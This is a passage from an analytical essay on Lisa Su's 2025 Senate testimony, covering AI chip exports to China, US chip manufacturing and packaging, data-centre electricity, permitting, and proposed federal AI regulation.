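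By February 2026 AMD had also applied for licences to sell the stronger MI325. Su declined to forecast Chinese MI308 sales beyond the first quarter, citing a "very dynamic situation". "We're still waiting," she said of the Chinese market (Sun, 2026, *AMD Returns to China, Reporting $390 Million in Q4 Revenue*).

AMD was thus trying to sell China accelerators more powerful than the MI308. This was not improper, since the government had invited applications. But the "allies" in Su's testimony were only part of the market AMD hoped to serve.

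### Did buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Su's warning depends on a Chinese supplier having chips to export. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend accelerators that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Kessler had an interest in defending the controls, and other estimates were higher. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 number. Even by Bloomberg's figures, Huawei had few chips to export in 2025, which supports Su's critics. If Huawei met its plan for 2026, the increase would support her narrower point that the alternatives would "mature over time".

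American approvals soon far exceeded these numbers. In November 2026 Mast used his powers as chairman to publish licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had sought to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and officials had approved more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

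By count, that is more than 17 times the roughly 50,000 H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier country through 2027, though the comparison is rough because the approved chips vary in power. Still, in six months the government had cleared far more accelerators for its main rival than the Biden administration had planned to allow most friendly countries in three years.

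Su's argument also leaves out the security risk of the approvals, which she declined to assess. According to the committee, all four named buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and Nvidia had proposed to supply some customers through possible smuggling fronts. Mast was campaigning for tighter controls, but these claims bear directly on that risk.

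However, the government's entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" and do not confirm any deliveries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Chinese government opposition is one likely reason for any shortfall. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. When the January 2026 rule came out, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a remark by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the stronger H200 too.

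If Beijing holds back purchases that Washington permits, American restrictions are not the only thing driving Chinese buyers to Huawei. That weakens the case for selling to China, because allowing sales would not lead Chinese companies to adopt American chips. A defender of Su could reply that Beijing learned from years of controls not to depend on American supply, much as Brad Smith said the caps had undermined confidence elsewhere. Both accounts fit China's behaviour, but they differ on what it would have done without the controls. Chinese leaders had wanted a domestic chip industry long before Washington restricted AI accelerators.

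The best-known case outside China is just as ambiguous. In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced that the country would deploy some 3,000 Huawei Ascend units by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. A middle-tier government's interest in Chinese accelerators fits Su's argument, but the announcement came a week after Washington dropped the caps, and Malaysia backed away soon after Washington warned against Ascend chips. US pressure may have deterred Malaysia when the prospect of easier access to American chips had not. One reversed announcement is too little evidence to settle the question.

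Her main prediction cannot be tested directly because the caps never took effect, so no cap forced a country to choose between waiting for American chips and buying from Huawei. Since May 2025 the United States has also made its own chips easier to get while discouraging the use of Huawei's, so a country that stays with American suppliers could be responding to either change. A fair test would compare two similar countries, one capped and one not, with the same freedom to buy Chinese chips.

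DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) reported in September that AMD was courting Chinese programmers and universities and promoting AI-capable personal computers and small devices. At the hearing, Su had described users attracting developers, but in China AMD is now trying to win developers first, an approach that does not depend on selling its most powerful accelerators there.

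## What did Su ask for at home on factories, power, permits and regulation?

Most of Su's five priorities were domestic. Few senators opposed more factories, engineers or electricity, so these requests met less resistance than looser export rules did. She made some of them in detail, but in others she asked for little more than speed.

### Chip factories and packaging

Su told Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, that policymakers should think about the chip supply chain "end to end". Chip plants print circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Other plants cut up the wafers, package the pieces with memory and test the finished parts, which then go into servers that also need testing. Su wanted all of this work to have "a footprint in the United States", with allied countries as partners. New wafer plants alone would not achieve that, because data centres can't use the silicon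 until it has been packaged.

In her prepared statement, Su counted AMD, slightly prematurely, among the first companies "producing leading-edge chips" at TSMC's new Arizona plant. Three weeks earlier, she had told reporters in Taipei that AMD was ready to start production at the plant (Lee, 2025, *AMD CEO says ready to start chip production at TSMC's plant*). In July, she was still expecting the first chips by the end of the year.

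Arizona chips also cost more than similar parts from Taiwan. Su put the difference at "more than 5% but less than 20%", according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025), and thought diversifying AMD's supply was worth it. AMD can probably afford this. At a gross margin of about 55 per cent, it spends roughly 45 cents per dollar of sales on making its products. If all of those costs rose by 5 to 20 per cent and AMD kept its prices the same, its gross profit would fall by two to nine cents per dollar of sales. The real drop should be smaller, since the 45 cents also pays for things that TSMC does not make in Arizona, such as memory.

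After the hearing, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked which other parts of the supply chain needed attention. Su named design, packaging and talent. For design she wanted "targeted tax incentives and refundable R&D credits". A refundable credit pays a company even if it owes no tax. Fabless companies such as AMD would benefit directly. Su argued that design determines a chip's performance and that other countries were investing heavily in it. But she had also told the senators that America already had the best AI accelerators, and a credit might partly pay for work AMD would do anyway.

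Her case for packaging is stronger because the United States lacks packaging capacity. Manufacturers increasingly stack the pieces of silicon in an accelerator, and most of the plants that can do this are in Asia. Su wrote that America still had time to lead in packaging but that "the window is closing".

A year later, many chips made in Arizona still had to travel to Asia for advanced packaging, TrendForce reported in June 2026. TSMC planned to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. The packaging company Amkor expects to start in early 2028 at a campus in Peoria, Arizona, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. Amkor raised its planned investment there from $2 billion to $7 billion and named Apple and Nvidia among the customers it and TSMC would supply. On 16 June 2026, TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement on packaging in Arizona, in a press release that Nenni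 (2026) reposted in *TSMC and Amkor Technology Announce Long Term Partnership to Accelerate Advanced Packaging*.

The Commerce Department awarded Amkor up to $407 million, according to *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, from the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The award is about 6 per cent of the planned investment. That roughly fits Su's advice that government support should draw in private investment "without distorting the market".

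Su was more guarded about tariffs. Maria Cantwell asked in writing how they would affect AMD's plans, and Su gave no estimate of the cost. She welcomed TSMC's decision to invest another $100 billion in the United States, warned that building advanced plants would take years, and added that it was "not viable to have 100 percent of semiconductor manufacturing in one location". Since the question was about tariffs, she was probably objecting politely to hopes of making every chip in America, though the remark could also apply to the industry's dependence on Taiwan. In another answer she supported trade policies that did not harm factory construction already under way. The 25 per cent chip tariff of January 2026 partly met that condition by exempting chips that support the US supply chain.

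### Engineers and researchers

At the hearing, Andy Kim asked Su to grade how well the country was developing talent. She gave no grade, but said the United States had the smartest engineers and needed more of them, including immigrants and international students. She was more pessimistic in her written answer to Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, saying that "right now, we are playing catch-up in too many areas". She listed shortages of researchers with doctorates who could design the most advanced models, of engineers who could apply AI in fields such as health care, and of chip engineers and technicians. She proposed remedies ranging from school science to visas for skilled workers, but set no target for either.

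Cantwell also asked about the effects of cuts to the National Science Foundation and university research. Su supported continued funding and wrote that if federal money shrank, "the private sector will need to provide additional funding and support". She did not say how much AMD would contribute. She had earlier testified to Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, that federal research allowed more speculative work than industry does, which suggests that companies would be an imperfect substitute.

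### Electricity

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Su whether chip plants use a lot of energy. She said they do, and that the country needed more power for manufacturing and data centres. He then asked whether solar panels and windmills powered the chips. "Today they are not," she replied, though she saw opportunities for them. Moreno wanted the witnesses to criticise the Biden administration for relying on wind and solar. Su let Brad Smith of Microsoft answer, and he asked for diverse energy sources.

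When Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked how to make chips run cooler, Su said AMD had seen "30 times improvement over the last few years". She was almost certainly referring to a target AMD had set itself for 2020 to 2025. According to AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, the target was for the performance per watt of a computing node, meaning four accelerators and their supporting processor and memory. AMD measured how fast each node multiplied large grids of numbers, at high precision for scientific work and at lower precision for AI training, and divided the speed by the node's rated power. It then adjusted for typical use and for overheads such as cooling, and weighted the two kinds of work by how much energy it expected them to use worldwide, which gave AI training almost nine-tenths of the weight.

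AMD's score stood at 28.3 with its 2024 products, so Su rounded up slightly in May. The following month AMD (2025) announced that its new MI350 accelerators had beaten the target with a 38-fold gain, enough to do the same calculations with 97 per cent less energy. The test measures how efficiently a node does arithmetic, not how much electricity a data centre uses to train a real model, when many nodes must exchange data and sometimes wait for one another.

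AMD's next target covers a whole rack of equipment, including networking and storage, which it wants to make 20 times as efficient by 2030 as in 2024. In August 2026 AMD estimated that it had reached a fourfold gain, ahead of schedule, though it had to model some of the performance of its newest accelerator. The method also assumes that developers will use less precise arithmetic. By AMD's estimates, four-bit numbers account for 40 per cent of the calculations for running models in 2026, up from none in 2024. Such numbers take less energy to process but hold less detail, so AMD can't take credit for the whole gain.

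Greater efficiency need not reduce the demand for electricity:

energy used = computing done ÷ computing per unit of energy

Energy use falls only when efficiency grows faster than the amount of computing. If computing rises 100-fold and efficiency rises 30-fold, energy use rises to about 3.3 times its original level (100 ÷ 30). With the 38-fold efficiency gain AMD reported, it would still rise to about 2.6 times.

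The AI industry has strong incentives to use efficiency gains for more computing. In his prepared statement for OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". Michael Intrator of CoreWeave told Luján that his company tries to get as much computing as it can from the power available at each site. AMD says its 2030 target would allow the same computing with a twentieth of the electricity, or 20 times the computing with the same electricity, but it doesn't expect the world to choose the electricity savings. AMD's *From Chips to Clusters* cites a projection that data centres' electricity demand will more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what Japan uses now.

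Local grids could face more strain even as chips improve. AMD expects two racks in 2030 to train a model that would have needed about 570 racks in 2024, in the same two weeks and with a twentieth of the electricity. Each new rack would therefore draw about 14 times as much power as an old one, roughly 670 kilowatts instead of 47. An operator that filled an existing building with the new racks would need a much larger grid connection.

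John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Su in writing what hardware makers could do about data centres' power use, which might reach 12 per cent of American electricity by 2028. She explained that moving data takes more energy the farther it travels from the accelerator, so AMD keeps adding memory close to the chip. She also wrote that households should not have to bear "the costs of growth", and that industry should work with utilities and policymakers to prevent this. She wanted industry to help financially, but she did not say which companies should pay and did not commit AMD to anything.

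Smith made more specific promises at the hearing. He said Microsoft would add as much electricity to the grid as its data centres used. In Wisconsin, it had proposed paying a higher rate so that its neighbours would not pay for grid improvements. Data centre operators would bear most of these costs, so supporting Su's principle would cost AMD little, though customers who spend more on power may have less to spend on chips.

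### Permits

Su asked for little on permits beyond faster building. She praised the data centre OpenAI was developing in Abilene, Texas, as proof of what happens when infrastructure can expand at the pace "that the private sector wants". When Cantwell later asked whether she expected construction delays, Su replied that the companies building the infrastructure could answer best.

Intrator, whose company CoreWeave needs new data centres, called the discussion around permitting "excruciating". He expected the problem to get worse as data centres used up the power system's spare capacity. In a written answer he said CoreWeave did not anticipate construction delays, but he described long waits for transformers and switchgear, a shortage of skilled workers, and local governments that struggled to handle applications. Simpler permits would help local governments process applications but would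 not relieve the shortage of transformers.

Smith told the senators that Microsoft had 872 permit applications in more than 40 countries when he last checked. In the United States, it could usually get local and state permits in six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers often took 18 to 24 months. Even if a company applies for all of them at once, the wetlands permit can hold up a site for nine to 18 months after the others are approved. AMD's efficiency plan includes a different accelerator for each year from 2024 to 2026, so a newer chip could well come out during the delay.

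Ted Budd was working with Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, on the FREE Act, which would let large projects qualify for permits by meeting published standards upfront instead of waiting for case-by-case decisions. Nobody asked Su about the bill, and she did not bring up any permitting law.

### Open ecosystems

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, contrasted AMD's open approach with what he understood to be Nvidia's closed one, and asked about the advantages and disadvantages. Su gave only advantages, saying that no single company has all the good ideas and that an open ecosystem lets buyers choose the best product at every level without depending on one supplier. She did not mention Nvidia in her reply, but AMD would gain more than Nvidia if customers could switch easily. A month later, AMD launched a new version of its open-source AI software at an event where it promoted "an Open AI Ecosystem".

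Earlier in the hearing, while making a different point, Altman told Kim that the AI stack would increasingly be "a jointly designed system", from the chip to the finished product, and that separating the layers would not work well in practice. A company that controls every layer can adjust them to suit one another, and AMD also credits this kind of joint design for its efficiency gains. Separate companies can also design jointly through shared standards, but they are at a disadvantage because agreeing on those standards takes time.

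Rosen asked in writing whether Congress should consider requiring products from different companies to work together, or securing computing power for researchers. Su wrote at length about the benefits of openness and warned against leaving too much capability "in the hands of a few companies or platforms". But she did not ask for a legal requirement or address researchers' access to computing power.

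### Standards, federal rules and safety

When Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set official standards, Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it," though he thought it could help. In her written answers, Su said NIST's risk management framework had improved customers' confidence because NIST had developed it in public. She thought industry groups should lead on chip design standards, while NIST should work with companies on cybersecurity and "silicon providence" (presumably provenance, or proof of where a chip came from).

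Ted Cruz, who said "standards" was often a code word for regulation, asked how harmful it would be to require prior approval for AI, as in Europe. Altman called the idea "disastrous", and Su said she agreed with his comments. He had also worried in those comments about "standards being set too early". Agreeing with that would be hard to reconcile with Su's answer to Cantwell, but she may have meant only to oppose prior approval.

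In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Su said she would appreciate an "aligned Federal approach" with "really thoughtful regulation". She did not endorse the ten-year period or explain what thoughtful regulation would require. Smith was willing to let the federal government lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", although he had earlier warned against requiring prior approval.

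Congress was still arguing about both questions in the autumn of 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

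Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Letting the government block releases is less strict than requiring prior approval for every model, but it is closer to what Altman feared than to the "light touch" he wanted. A single federal approach may therefore bring more federal control than the witnesses had in mind. Neither draft was close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that consensus was elusive and that Donald Trump remained opposed to regulation.

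The 2025 hearing can be criticized for neglecting safety. Cruz had called it to discuss removing barriers, and most of the questions were about how to win. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked Altman's preference for responding to problems as they emerge, arguing that biased algorithms were already harming people who applied for mortgages and jobs. Brian Schatz said the country needed to "understand what we are racing for". Several senators asked about deepfakes, privacy and children, but hardly anyone raised the possibility that people might lose control of very advanced AI. Fetterman came closest when he asked about the "singularity", and Altman answered that the technology called for "humility and some caution".

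Altman told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, and he supported stricter protections for children and tests by outside experts. Smith favoured labels on AI-generated images and thought the law should probably ban some deepfakes. Nobody at the hearing asked Su about the safety of AI models. She told Rosen that protecting chips from intruders was a high priority for AMD, but she did not say whether or how a chip company should help prevent harm from the models that run on its products.
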